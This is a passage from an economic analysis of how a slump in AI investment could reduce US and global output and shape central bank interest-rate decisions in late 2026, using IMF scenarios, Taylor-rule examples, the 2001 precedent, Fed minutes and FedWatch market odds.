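A fall in AI investment reduces output directly. When a hyperscaler cancels a data centre, builders and equipment makers lose the work within months. In the earlier example, a 25% cut in AI spending reduced US GDP by 0.4% after subtracting imports. The IMF warned in January that a sharp decline could also force a costly reallocation of capital and labour. Electricians can move to housing projects fairly quickly, but a half-built data centre with cooling for thousands of servers is hard to use for anything else.

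Falling share prices would also make households poorer, and they would spend less. If US shares lose $10 trillion and their owners cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, then:

$10 trillion × 0.03 = $300 billion

That is about 1% of US GDP. The US stock market is worth 226% of GDP, so a $10 trillion loss is a fall of only about 14%. If prices never recovered, the $3 trillion that US shares had lost by the afternoon of 5 November would reduce spending by $90 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP.

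Three cents is a rule of thumb, and economists' estimates mostly lie between 2 and 5 cents. Within that range, a $10 trillion loss would reduce spending by $200 billion to $500 billion. The effect on US output would be somewhat smaller, because foreigners own some of the shares and Americans spend part of their money on imports. It would also take time, because most shares belong to rich households, who can keep spending as before for a while, and few people cut back over a fall that reverses within a month. If share prices stayed low, spending would remain $300 billion a year below its old path, but growth would suffer mainly in the year or two when households were cutting back.

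The damage would spread through credit to firms that have nothing to do with AI. A bank or fund that has lost money on data-centre loans has less to lend, so a bakery chain may have to pay a higher rate on a loan for new shops or delay opening them. AI companies were already facing some of these problems in October. During the week of the Bangkok meetings, CoreWeave's bonds came under pressure, and two Australian data-centre companies postponed their stock market listings because of volatile markets, according to 凤凰网.

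The IMF expected in January that a severe correction would also raise borrowing costs for countries with little technology industry, including low-income countries already heavily in debt. On 16 October Indonesian shares fell by 11.6%, their largest one-day drop in 28 years, according to the Chinese finance portal CFi.CN. The portal attributes the turmoil in emerging markets to expectations of higher US interest rates as well as doubts about AI investment, so AI can explain only part of the fall.

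A slowdown in the AI industry would spread through trade to the countries that make the hardware. Georgieva told AFP that it "would be felt across the world". Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's chief economist, said that global trade grew by 8.3% between 2023 and 2025 and would have grown by only about 4.6% without AI-related products, AFP reports. Those products therefore accounted for nearly half of the increase. According to Lawder, the countries whose forecasts the IMF raised because they supply AI hardware include South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. These countries would be among the first to lose orders, followed by their suppliers and the countries that sell them cars or food.

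In these examples, lower investment reduces US GDP by 0.4% and lower household spending reduces it by about 1%. The IMF's estimate is 1.8%, which leaves 0.4% for credit, trade and knock-on effects. The totals fit partly by luck, because the examples use round numbers and not the IMF's model. Still, they suggest that the IMF's estimate is a reasonable size, and that a downturn could reduce US GDP more through lower spending by shareholders than through lower investment. For South Korea and Taiwan, the largest losses would probably come through trade.

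### Why the January estimate was smaller

In January 2026 the IMF cited a scenario from its October 2025 *World Economic Outlook* in which global growth was 0.4 percentage points lower. That figure is a loss of growth, while the October 2026 figure is a loss in the level of GDP, so the nearly threefold difference between them doesn't show that the staff's estimate of the damage grew. If growth were 0.4 points lower for three years in a row, GDP would end up about 1.2% below the baseline, which is close to the October 2026 figure.

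The earlier scenario also assumed a different shock, a moderate correction in AI share prices combined with tighter financial conditions. The IMF said in January that the losses would be larger if investment in technology fell sharply, productivity gains disappointed and share prices fell further. The October scenario includes a sharp fall in investment, so its loss should be larger by the staff's reasoning in January.

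The boom had also grown. Between September 2025 and October 2026, analysts nearly doubled their forecasts of what five large technology companies would invest in 2026, and the companies were borrowing more of the money. Cutting that investment by a quarter would therefore remove nearly twice as much demand. The published figures do not show how much of the difference comes from the larger boom and how much from the harsher assumptions.

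### The 2001 downturn as a check

The collapse of the dot-com boom is the closest precedent. US growth fell from 4.1% in 2000 to 1.0% in 2001 and recovered only to 1.7% in 2002. The recession lasted from March to November 2001 and was one of the mildest on record, with GDP falling by well under 1% from its peak. World growth fell from nearly 5% in 2000 to about 2.5% in 2001.

To compare this with the IMF's scenario, the loss has to be measured in the level of GDP. If the US economy had grown by 3% in both 2001 and 2002, its GDP in 2002 would have been about 3% higher than it was. The 1.8% loss in the IMF's scenario is a bit more than half of that. IMF staff also thought in January that US shares were about half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom, so the two losses are roughly in proportion to the overvaluation. The technology crash alone reduced GDP by less than 3%, because the terrorist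 attacks of September 2001 and the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom also hurt the economy in those years.

The dot-com crash casts some doubt on the wealth calculation. US shares lost nearly half their value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet consumer spending kept growing by about 2.5% a year. Business investment, which fell in both 2001 and 2002, caused much more of the weakness. Shareholders may respond less than the 3-cent rule implies, or other changes may have hidden their response. House prices were rising, Congress cut taxes, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates quickly because inflation was low.

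Households could count on less of that help in 2027, because inflation was well above target in late 2026, government debt was high and mortgage rates had risen. The stock market was also much larger relative to the economy. However, a fall in equipment investment would do less direct harm to the United States if most of the equipment came from abroad. The harm would instead fall on the exporting countries, as it did in 2001, when orders for electronics collapsed and the economies of Taiwan and Singapore both shrank.

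### Reasons the loss could be larger or smaller

The IMF did not assign probabilities to the scenarios or say which was most likely, according to 凤凰网. The 1.1% figure is an estimate of how much a downturn might reduce global GDP, so a central bank has to judge for itself how likely one is. The expected loss is about 0.1% of global GDP if the probability is 10%, and over 0.4% if it is 40%, which is enough to matter for an ordinary forecast.

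Debt is the main reason the loss could be larger. Economic models usually assume that damage grows roughly in proportion to the fall in share prices, but when investors and companies have borrowed heavily, a larger fall can set off forced sales and defaults that a smaller one would not. Georgieva's October article describes a severe case in which a correction cascades through the highly leveraged AI industry and the losses spread abroad. 凤凰网 reports that Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, noted how much cash the hyperscalers had when the boom began. That cash protects the hyperscalers' own lenders better than it protects lenders to the smaller companies that depend on their orders.

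An AI slowdown could also coincide with more trouble in energy markets. The October *World Economic Outlook* has a separate scenario for shocks to commodity and bond markets. But AFP reports that economists at Moody's Analytics have warned that a long war in the Middle East could "puncture" the AI boom by raising energy costs and interest rates. If one shock causes the other, looking at each scenario alone understates the risk.

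US Treasury officials think the IMF is too pessimistic. In October they pointed to record share prices and strong output in the United States and to improvement in Japan, CFi.CN reports. They also argued that US policies on tax, trade, energy and deregulation were creating the conditions for more investment, higher productivity and lasting growth, and that American innovations such as AI could be a positive shock. They were defending their own government's policies, but US growth in the third quarter, later reported at an annualised 4.3%, partly supports their view.

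The record share prices are a weaker argument, because the IMF's third scenario starts from high prices, and within three weeks US shares had their worst day since April 2025. Strong growth is evidence that the baseline was too low, but it does not reduce the loss in the scenario. If the growth came from AI investment, an abrupt end to that investment would cause a larger loss.

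## How a central bank would take an AI slowdown into account

Central banks have no special procedure for AI, so a fall in AI investment would affect a rate decision by changing the forecast of output and inflation, much as a housing slump or a new tariff would.

### From new data to a new rate path

The earliest signs would come from company announcements and trade figures. For example, two hyperscalers might cut their budgets for the coming year, and South Korea's chip exports might fall for two months in a row. The central bank's economists would have to start from these partial signs, because GDP figures come out about a month after a quarter ends and later revisions can be large.

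The central bank's forecasters would estimate how far AI spending will fall, subtract the part that would have gone on imports, and add the effects of lower share prices and tighter credit. They would compare the resulting output forecast with potential output to get the output gap, which helps them forecast inflation. The policymakers would then choose the path for the policy rate that they think will return inflation to target over the next two or three years with the least loss of output.

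The path of the policy rate matters because a lender offering a bakery a five-year loan has to guess what the rate will be over all five years. If investors expect three quarter-point increases and the central bank signals only one, borrowing becomes cheaper that day, although the policy rate has not moved. A central bank can therefore take a slowdown into account by signalling fewer increases, without cutting rates.

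Deniz Igan, a division chief in the IMF's research department, advises central banks to explain how they interpret data and how they would react, without announcing exactly what they will do next. In *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (2026), an interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai, she notes that some have begun to do this by publishing scenarios. The IMF's AI scenarios show why this approach helps. If suppliers cannot keep up with AI orders, US inflation is 0.4 percentage points higher by 2028 and the Federal Reserve's policy rate is about 0.7 points higher. If investors lose confidence instead, US shares fall by 20% and weaker demand is a reason to lower rates. A central bank that had promised a series of rate increases would then have to break its promise.

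### The Taylor rule

In 1993 John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, proposed a formula that came close to the Fed's actual decisions over the previous few years:

rate = neutral rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

If inflation is on target and the output gap is zero, the rule gives the neutral rate plus inflation. Inflation appears twice in the formula, so each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points. If the rate rose by only one point, the inflation-adjusted rate would not change and would do nothing to slow spending. Each extra point on the output gap raises the rate by half a point.

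The rule roughly reproduces the IMF's figure for the bottleneck scenario. Extra inflation of 0.4 percentage points raises the interest rate by 0.6 points, and an output gap only 0.2 points higher would bring the increase to 0.7 points.

No major central bank follows the rule mechanically. Most work from forecasts, usually move in quarter-point steps, and use judgement. The Fed publishes several versions of the rule in its reports to Congress as a reference. Here the rule helps show how much each effect of an AI slowdown would matter.

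### An illustrative slowdown

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the 1.8% loss of US output, which is the IMF's estimate for a sharp AI downturn. Suppose the neutral rate is 1%, inflation is 3%, the target is 2% and the output gap is +0.5%. The rule gives:

1 + 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.75%

AI investment then collapses. Output falls by 1.8%, which takes the output gap to −1.3%, and inflation falls to 2.7%:

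1 + 2.7 + 0.5 × (2.7 − 2) + 0.5 × (−1.3) = 3.40%

The rate drops by 1.35 points, just over five quarter-point cuts. Weaker output accounts for 0.9 points of that and lower inflation for 0.45. The assumed fall in inflation is close to the 0.36 points that the earlier Phillips curve gives with k = 0.2.

An AI slump could also lower potential output. Companies would install fewer servers, adopt AI more slowly and lay off specialists who need time to find other work. Lower rates can revive spending, but they can't replace the output of data centres that companies didn't build. If potential output falls by 0.6%, the output gap is only −0.7% and the rule gives 3.70%.

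| Case | Neutral rate | Inflation | Output gap | Rate from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 1.0% | 3.0% | +0.5% | 4.75% |
| AI slowdown | 1.0% | 2.7% | −1.3% | 3.40% |
| AI slowdown, potential output 0.6% lower | 1.0% | 2.7% | −0.7% | 3.70% |
| AI slowdown, lower neutral rate | 0.5% | 2.7% | −1.3% | 2.90% |
| AI slowdown, weaker currency | 1.0% | 3.0% | −1.3% | 3.85% |
| AI slowdown with an energy shock | 1.0% | 3.6% | −1.3% | 4.75% |

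Policymakers would struggle to tell the second row from the third during the slump. The economist Athanasios Orphanides showed in 2001 that the rule gives very different rates with the data policymakers had at the time than with the revised data published later, largely because estimates of potential output change. In 2026 nobody could say how much AI had already added to US potential output. An error of one percentage point in the output gap changes the rule's rate by half a point.

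The central bank should subtract the 1.35 points from the rate it would otherwise have set. If it had planned to raise its rate from 4.75% to 5.25%, it would instead cut it to 3.90% in response to the full slowdown. If policymakers thought the slowdown had only a 20% probability and simply weighted its effect accordingly, they should set the rate 0.27 points lower than planned, which means skipping about one planned increase.

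### The neutral rate and the currency

When the neutral rate falls, the interest rate given by the rule falls by the same amount. If the slump reduces firms' demand for loans and the neutral rate falls by half a percentage point, the rule gives 2.90% instead of 3.40%. Central bankers would notice the fall in the neutral rate only indirectly, when spending turned out weaker than expected.

A weaker currency works in the opposite direction. Suppose the dollar falls by 10%. Most foreign suppliers set their US prices in dollars and are slow to change them, so consumer prices might rise by only 0.3% over the following year. That would still keep inflation at 3% and the rule's result at 3.85%. The central bank could disregard some of this rise, because the currency's fall stops adding to inflation once import prices have adjusted.

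Central banks in poorer countries would have less choice. Investors tend to move money to assets they consider safe in a market slump, and the IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* reportedly warns of pressure on emerging economies' exchange rates and tighter credit there. If Indonesia's exports and currency fell together, for example, a rate cut would help exporters and builders but could weaken the rupiah further and make imported fuel more expensive.

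### If energy prices are rising too

Higher energy prices could cancel the case for lower rates. In the example, an energy-driven rise in inflation of only 0.9 points, from 2.7% to 3.6%, would bring the rule's result back to 4.75%. This calculation excludes the damage that expensive energy does to output.

The standard advice, which central banks usually follow, is to "look through" a rise in energy prices, meaning they leave the policy rate alone and wait for inflation to come down. The IMF noted in April 2026 that a single central bank can do little about the price of energy. A one-off rise in petrol prices also drops out of the yearly inflation rate after twelve months. The choice of whether to look through the rise matters as much as the AI slowdown. A central bank would set a rate of 3.40% if it looked through the extra 0.9 points and 4.75% if it did not.

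A central bank can look through a rise in inflation only while people expect inflation to return to target. If the policy rate is 4% and expected inflation rises from 2% to 3%, the inflation-adjusted rate falls from 2% to 1%, so policy becomes looser without any decision by the central bank. Workers who expect higher prices also ask for larger raises, and firms that expect higher wages raise prices in advance. When expectations rise like this, the IMF advises central banks to act firmly to bring them back down.

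Igan also distinguishes between the fear of losing energy supplies and actually losing them. Political tension alone tends to raise prices temporarily, and central banks can often wait. When supplies stop, the effects on inflation and output are usually larger and last longer, so central banks need to tighten. Iran had kept the Strait of Hormuz shut for months by autumn 2026, so her distinction is a reason not to wait. Even when central banks look through a shock, she wants them to watch whether price increases spread to core goods and services, whether wages rise faster, and whether expectations change.

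The October forecasts gave little reassurance about this kind of spread. IMF staff expected worldwide core inflation to be 3.9% in 2026 and still 3.7% in 2027, according to ThaiPublica's *IMF ชี้เศรษฐกิจโลกฟื้นตัวแกร่ง* (2026), a Thai report on the release of the forecasts. They expected headline inflation to fall by 0.6 percentage points over the same period. Inflation had also been above target for five and a half years, Georgieva said in a speech on 7 October, reported in AsiaOne's *IMF chief warns energy shock, growing debt and AI risks* (2026). After that long, people are less likely to believe a promise that inflation will soon return to 2%.

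An AI slowdown would make it safer for central banks to look through high energy prices, because workers find it harder to win large raises when firms are cutting jobs. Igan thinks tighter policy is more necessary where an AI boom adds to energy inflation than where activity is already weak. A slump in AI investment would move the United States or South Korea part of the way from the first situation to the second. This is probably the best economic argument for Georgieva's remark.

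The decision is harder because petrol prices reach consumers within weeks, while weaker demand takes a year or so to lower inflation. In the first months of a slump, central bankers would therefore see falling orders and high inflation at once. The European Central Bank was in a similar position in July 2008, when expensive oil had taken euro area inflation to about 4%. It raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point, then started cutting three months later as the financial crisis spread. Inflation had fallen below zero by the middle of 2009. Several central banks made the opposite mistake in 2021 by treating high inflation as temporary, and they had to raise rates very quickly in 2022.

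### Why market swings complicate the decision

Falling share prices restrain spending even if the central bank does nothing. The 20% fall in the IMF's scenario would reduce demand by about 1.4% of GDP under the 3-cent rule of thumb, and this would lower the interest rate given by the Taylor rule by 0.7 percentage points.

That result depends on share prices staying low. If they soon recover, a central bank that has cut rates will have stimulated an economy with above-target inflation. Waiting carries little risk after one bad day. Even if prices never recovered, the $3 trillion that US shares lost on 5 November would lower the rule's result by only about 0.15 points, less than one quarter-point cut.

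In October 1987 US shares lost about a fifth of their value in a single day, and the Fed lowered interest rates. The economy still grew by more than 4% in 1988, so the crash was a poor predictor of growth, though the rate cuts may have helped to prevent a recession. The Fed was raising rates again by that spring, and the cuts did little lasting harm because it reversed them quickly.

Policymakers also have to avoid counting the same loss twice. The IMF's estimate of a 1.8% fall in US output already includes the effect of lower share prices. A central bank that cut interest rates once because of that estimate and again because the market had fallen would cut them too much.

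Bond prices create a circular problem. If shares fall and investors expect a rate cut, bond yields drop and borrowing becomes cheaper before the central bank has acted. Policymakers might then conclude that conditions are easy enough and leave the policy rate unchanged. That would disappoint investors, yields would rise again, and shares might fall further. Averaging market interest rates over time helps a little. The Bank of England, for instance, bases its forecasts on a 15-working-day average, which reduces the effect of any single day's movement.

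Sometimes markets stop functioning because too many investors have to sell at once. This happened in Britain in September 2022, when falling government bond prices forced pension funds that had used borrowed money to sell more bonds. The Bank of England bought about £19 billion of bonds over two and a half weeks, then stopped. Less than three weeks later it raised its policy rate by 0.75 points because inflation was still far too high. Emergency lending or temporary purchases could similarly contain a wave of margin calls on AI shares without lower interest rates, but they would not help builders and chip suppliers who had lost their orders.

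### Whether central banks should act against booms

Some economists think central banks should raise rates during a boom in asset prices, before a crash forces them to respond. Others think share prices should affect the policy rate only if they change the central bank's forecast.

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Fed, and Mark Gertler argued for the narrower approach in *Monetary Policy and Asset Price Volatility* (1999). In their model, a bubble makes firms look richer, so they can borrow and invest more until it bursts. A central bank that responds strongly to expected inflation keeps both output and inflation fairly stable, and gains little by also responding to share prices. One that responds weakly to inflation but raises rates when shares rise can reduce output while the bubble is still growing.

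Stephen Cecchetti and three co-authors disagreed in *Asset Prices and Central Bank Policy* (2000). They thought modest rate increases when asset prices were clearly misaligned would make the economy more stable, partly because investors who expected those increases would be less likely to create a bubble. Two years later Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argued that asset booms do the most damage when credit is also growing quickly, and that the losses may come too late to appear in a normal two-year forecast. Their argument applies better to the AI boom in 2026 than in its early years, when companies paid for most of the investment themselves.

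The practical objection is that interest rates can't be targeted at one industry. In the earlier example, shares in a fast-growing company fall by a quarter only if investors permanently demand a higher return. If a central bank raises the required return by one percentage point for only two years, the same formula implies a fall of about 2%. The fall could be larger if the increase also made investors less confident. Meanwhile, families would pay more for mortgages, while hyperscalers with plenty of cash might not change their plans.

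Sweden's experience shows that acting early can do harm. Its central bank raised its policy rate from 0.25% in 2010 to 2% in 2011, partly out of concern about household debt. Inflation then fell to around zero, well below the 2% target, and by early 2015 the policy rate was negative. Lars Svensson, a board member who voted against several of the increases, argued that the increases had raised unemployment without making household finances much safer.

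The dispute mattered less than usual in late 2026 because US inflation was above target and AI was adding to demand, so Bernanke and Gertler's approach also supported tight policy. It would matter more if inflation returned to 2% while borrowing kept pushing up AI share prices. In the IMF's *Resilience in a World of Uncertainty* (2025), Georgieva recommended strong supervision of the financial system together with "judicious monetary policy", which is consistent with either view.

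### The worry about rescuing investors

If investors believe the central bank will cut rates whenever shares fall, they will take more risk. Traders called this belief the "Greenspan put", after Alan Greenspan, Fed chair from 1987 to 2006. A put is a contract that limits its owner's loss by letting them sell an asset at a fixed price.

The data-centre company described earlier is worth 100 and owes 70. If its managers believe the central bank will stop any fall at 20%, the debt looks safe, and they may borrow another 5. The expected rescue therefore makes the company more fragile and a larger slump more likely.

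A central bank can create this impression without intending to protect anyone. Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen found in *The Economics of the Fed Put* (2021) that falls in the stock market had predicted Fed rate cuts since the mid-1990s. They attribute this mainly to the Fed's concern that shareholders would spend less after losing wealth. This is the narrow approach Bernanke and Gertler recommend, but to a trader it looks much like a rescue. Central banks can reduce the problem by taking rising share prices into account as readily as falling ones, and by explaining each rate cut in terms of output and inflation.

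### What the Federal Reserve did in 2001

The Fed was slow to react to the end of the dot-com boom. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000. In May, when the index had lost about a quarter of its value, the Fed raised its policy rate by half a point to 6.5% because it was worried about inflation. It kept the rate there for the rest of the year, and by the end of December the Nasdaq had lost half its value.

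On 3 January 2001 the Fed cut its policy rate by half a point without waiting for its next scheduled meeting. It cited weaker sales and production, lower consumer confidence, tight conditions in some financial markets, and high energy prices, which were reducing what households and firms could buy. Because inflation was under control, the Fed could treat expensive energy as a reason to cut. By December it had cut the rate eleven times, to 1.75%.

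The Taylor rule explains about 4.2 points of the 4.75-point reduction. Consumer price inflation fell from 3.4% in December 2000 to 1.6% a year later, which takes 2.7 points off the rate. The economy barely grew in 2001 while potential output rose by perhaps 3%, so the output gap fell by about 3 points, which takes off another 1.5.

But much of the fall in inflation came from cheaper oil. Core inflation hardly changed in 2001, and with core instead of headline inflation in the formula, the rule supports cuts of only about 1.4 points. The Fed cut much further because it expected core inflation to fall later, which it did in 2002. A central bank facing an AI slump in 2027 could also argue that inflation will fall later, but it would have less evidence, because the IMF assumes that oil will still cost about $87 a barrel that year.

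The Nasdaq rose by 14% on the day of the Fed's first rate cut but still ended 2001 about a fifth lower than it had started. The Fed lowered its rate to 1% in the following years, and the more serious criticism, from Taylor, is that it helped to cause the housing boom by keeping rates too low for too long. Bernanke disagreed and put more of the blame on careless mortgage lending.

### Whether Georgieva's remark changed the IMF's advice

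In the months before November, the IMF urged central banks to be tough on inflation. In August, Georgieva wanted them to be "laser focused" on price stability (Bloomberg, *IMF chief urges action on rising fiscal risks*). On 20 September she said that "many central banks have to tighten" (闫, 2026, *IMF chief says world economy faces multiple risks despite resilience*). In her speech on 7 October she recommended a "prudently hawkish bias", or a preference for higher rates, in many countries and called increases by the Fed, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan "highly appropriate" (AsiaOne). The following week Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's chief economist, urged central banks to adopt a restrictive stance (东方财富网, 2026, *IMF首席经济学家Tenreyro敦促各国央行采取“紧缩性政策立场”*).

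The October *World Economic Outlook* recommended that each country fit monetary policy to its circumstances and put price stability first. According to China Securities Journal's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期* (2026), it said policy would have to tighten further if commodity prices, technology investment and other factors kept adding to inflation. If technology investment stopped adding to inflation, part of the case for further tightening would disappear. Georgieva's November statement follows directly from this advice, though it still described the task as a "fight against stubborn inflation", as quoted by EconoTimes.

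Georgieva made a similar argument in April, according to Quinn's *CBs Can Hold But Hike Fast If Price Expectations Rise*. She said central banks should wait and watch but "step in firmly with rate hikes" if inflation expectations became unstable. If tighter financial conditions then added a negative demand shock to the supply shock, she said, monetary policy would return to "a delicate balancing act". The AI slowdown she described in November would be a demand shock of that kind.

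The IMF's *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities* (2026), also from April, sets a higher threshold. It calls for monetary and fiscal policy to be ready to support the economy if financial conditions tighten sharply and global activity deteriorates markedly. In November Georgieva spoke of any slowdown in AI-driven growth, without saying how severe it had to be. She also asked for less, since central banks can take a small slowdown into account by raising rates slightly less than planned.

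Her August call for a "laser" focus on prices is also compatible with this. A central bank that cared only about inflation would still respond to an AI slump, because weaker demand lowers inflation. Without the output gap, the Taylor rule in the example would still cut the rate from 4.50% to 4.05%. That cut of 0.45 points is a third of the 1.35-point cut under the full rule. The practical difference between the August and November remarks depends on how much weight a central bank gives to output for its own sake. The Fed has a legal duty to support employment as well as stable prices, so it would probably respond more than the European Central Bank, whose main duty is price stability.

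The emphasis of Georgieva's remarks changed over time. In September and early October, she presented disappointment with AI mainly as a shock to the financial system. At the Bangkok meetings, 凤凰网 reports, she said that if people gave up on AI because productivity gains did not come at once, that would become a problem for policymakers. In November, a day after the sell-off, she linked an AI slowdown directly to interest-rate decisions.

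An AI slump would also affect her advice on government debt. In October she wanted heavily indebted rich countries to reduce their deficits, partly to ease pressure on monetary policy. During a boom, lower public spending helps central banks by reducing excess demand. If governments made the same cuts while AI investment was falling, both would weaken demand, and central banks would have to lower rates further or accept a deeper downturn.

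## What central banks did in autumn 2026

Several major central banks were already raising interest rates when Georgieva asked them to take an AI slowdown into account. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank each raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point in September, then paused at the end of October. US shares plunged a week later, on 5 November, so the fall cannot have influenced those pauses, and neither bank was due to decide again until December. Australia's central bank raised its rate in the first days of November.

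### The Fed's pause

The Fed's September rate increase was its first since July 2023. All 12 voters supported it, although President Trump had pressed for a cut for months (Rogers, 2026, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*). On 28 October the Fed kept its policy rate at 3.75% to 4% by 10 votes to 2 (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted to raise it another quarter point. A governor and a regional president had not dissented together since 1992. Warsh said the "monetary medicine" was starting to work (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*).

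The vote made the committee look more united than it was. Nineteen officials take part in the debate, but only 12 vote. According to the minutes, which the Fed published on 18 November, "some" of the 19 favoured an increase, and a few of those who accepted the pause called it "a close call".

Before deciding, most supporters of the pause wanted to see how financing conditions changed, how the economy responded to the September increase, and whether demand from AI investment would last, according to 东方财富网's *美联储10月会议纪要：几乎所有官员认为仍需进一步加息* (2026). Georgieva recommended something similar nine days after the meeting. The officials treated a slowdown in AI investment as an open question that could change how far rates had to rise.

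Delaying the next rate increase had little effect on borrowing costs because investors already expected it. Suppose a bank sets the rate on a two-year loan at the average policy rate it expects over those two years. If it is sure that a quarter-point increase is coming in six weeks, the delay lowers that average by less than 0.02 percentage points. Several Fed officials made a similar argument in October, saying a pause was less risky because market expectations for December and 2027 roughly matched what officials considered appropriate. The argument holds only while investors keep expecting the increase. If a fall in AI shares convinced the bank that the increase would never come, its loan rate would fall by almost a quarter of a point, and the Fed would lose tightening it had counted on.

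Officials who wanted to raise rates in October thought policy was "not sufficiently restrictive", and a few warned that delay could force a larger, more disruptive increase later. The inflation figures support them. After subtracting inflation, the Fed's policy rate was close to zero using October's headline rate of about 4%, and about 1.1% using a core rate of 2.8%. Assuming a neutral rate of 1% and no output gap, the Taylor rule gives a policy rate of 4.2% using core inflation and 6% using headline inflation, so even an official who ignored energy prices could justify one more increase.

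Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, wanted a half-point increase in December and thought several more might have to follow. ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports his argument that core inflation had run at an annual rate of about 3.5% over the previous three months. If he was using the same price index as the 2.8% yearly figure, core inflation had averaged about 2.6% in the nine months before that. Waller also worried that businesses had come to believe customers would accept price increases of about 3%. If that belief spreads, inflation may not subside when oil gets cheaper.

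Jeffrey Roach, chief economist at LPL Financial, expected a smaller step because he thought the November and December inflation figures would be much better.

### AI in the Fed's minutes

Fed officials had discussed AI as a reason to raise rates since at least June. The minutes of that month's meeting describe scenarios in which inflation stayed high because of strong AI-related demand, the conflict in the Middle East or tariffs. In those scenarios, almost all officials thought they would probably have to raise rates, according to Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026). These scenarios were not yet the main forecast. Many officials still thought rates should end the year at or slightly below their June level, while many others favored higher rates.

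Il Sole 24 Ore reports that officials at the July meeting discussed two separate risks from AI. Some thought the investment boom was already pushing up prices or soon would. Officials also discussed the risk that, if technology companies' expected earnings were revised down, share prices could fall broadly and hurt the financial institutions most exposed to the industry.

By October, AI was part of the discussion of growth, inflation and financial stability. Fed minutes do not name speakers and indicate only roughly how many officials held each view.

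| View of AI in the October minutes | How many officials | What it implied for rates |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for data-centre equipment was raising the prices of consumer technology and spreading to other industries | Many | Higher |
| Total demand could outrun supply if production capacity grew too slowly | Several | Higher |
| Price pressure could fade as capacity and productivity grew | A few | Lower, later |
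| AI investment could earn less than expected | Nearly all took up the risk | Lower, if it happened |
| AI-related debt was growing fast, much of it through complex and opaque structures | Most | No direct effect, but a larger loss if AI disappointed |

Nearly all officials talked about the risk that AI would disappoint, and nearly all expected to raise rates further. These positions are compatible because price pressure from AI was already visible and belonged in the main forecast, while a slump was only a possibility. As in the earlier example with a 20% probability, a possible slump justifies a slightly lower rate than would otherwise be set, but that rate can still be higher than the current one.

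According to the minutes, a "vast majority" of the 19 officials worried that inflation could persist even if petrol prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and AI construction faded. This fits the estimate that AI accounted for only about a twentieth of US inflation. An AI slowdown would therefore have to create real slack in the US economy to change the Fed's course much. Officials saw no such slack in October, because they judged employment to be close to its maximum.

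US growth was uneven, so a slump in AI investment could quickly weaken the economy. Officials described AI investment, data-centre construction and manufacturing as strong but housing as weak, and mortgage rates had passed 7%. Higher interest rates hurt housing first. If AI investment also fell, the economy would depend mainly on consumer spending, some of which depended on high share prices. Several officials expected AI to raise productivity, but said the timing, size and distribution of the gains were very uncertain. None of this supported Warsh's earlier argument that AI would soon allow lower rates.

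### How traders' expectations changed

Most published odds of a Fed move come from FedWatch, a tool run by the exchange operator CME Group. It uses the prices of futures contracts that pay out according to the average policy rate in a given month. From these it works out the average increase that traders expect at a meeting, then divides the probability between the two nearest quarter-point steps. If traders expect an average increase of 0.27 percentage points:

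probability of a half-point increase = (0.27 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 8%

The other 92% goes to a quarter-point increase, and none goes to a pause. A "100%" chance of an increase therefore means only that traders expect, on average, an increase of at least a quarter of a point, and some may still be betting on a pause.

*Stocks Tried to Bounce and Blew It* (Spivak, 2026) reports that on 4 November markets expected just one more Fed rate increase in 2027, despite good data on jobs and manufacturing. On 6 November, the day after the share-price fall, markets put the chance of a quarter-point increase in December at 72.8%, according to *Markets Put December Fed Increase Odds at 72.8% Before Jobs Report* (EconoTimes, 2026). They put the chance that the Fed would still not have moved by the end of its January meeting at 21.6%.

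| Date | No change | Quarter-point increase | Half-point increase | Average expected increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November, before the jobs report | 27.2% | 72.8% | 0% | 0.18 points |
| 13 November | 0% | 89.7% | 10.3% | 0.28 points |
| 18 November | 0% | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.27 points |
| 3 December | 0% | 92.5% | 7.5% | 0.27 points |
| 4 December, after the jobs report | 0% | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0.26 points |

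The averages are calculated from the probabilities. The figures for 13 and 18 November come from Rogers, and those for December come from EconoTimes' *Markets Price 94.6% Chance of a 25-Basis-Point Fed Hike Dec. 9* (2026).

The large change came between the first two rows. A strong jobs report on 6 November helped shares recover part of the previous day's loss (Barrett, 2026, *What’s really behind Wall Street’s post-election whiplash*). Within a week of that loss, October's inflation figure had come in higher than expected and traders' odds of a December rate increase had risen to nearly 100% (Scott, 2026, *Dow Jones Industrial Average (DJIA) and S&P 500 Slide*).

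The second wave of selling slightly lowered expectations of a Fed rate increase. US shares had their worst week in more than a year, and bond traders began to reconsider how far the Fed would raise rates, according to Ehsan's *This Stock Market Selloff Could Block the Fed’s Rate Hikes* (2026). 中金在线's *下月加息概率不再100%* (2026) reports that by 23 November the S&P 500 and the Dow were both more than 10% below their recent highs and traders no longer fully expected a December increase. The average expected increase on FedWatch had fallen below a quarter of a point, but it was above that level again by early December.

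November's jobs report, published on 4 December, mainly affected bets on a half-point increase, the odds of which fell from 12.5% just before the report to 5.1% just after, according to 东方财富网's *CME FedWatch：美联储12月加息预期仍为100%* (2026). Traders had also come to expect fewer increases in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Markets Retain Next Week's Fed Hike Bets as 2027 Expectations Ease* (2026). They may have seen inflation as the immediate problem and an AI slowdown as a later one, but they could also have lowered their expectations for 2027 because they thought inflation would fall by itself.

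### The euro area and Britain

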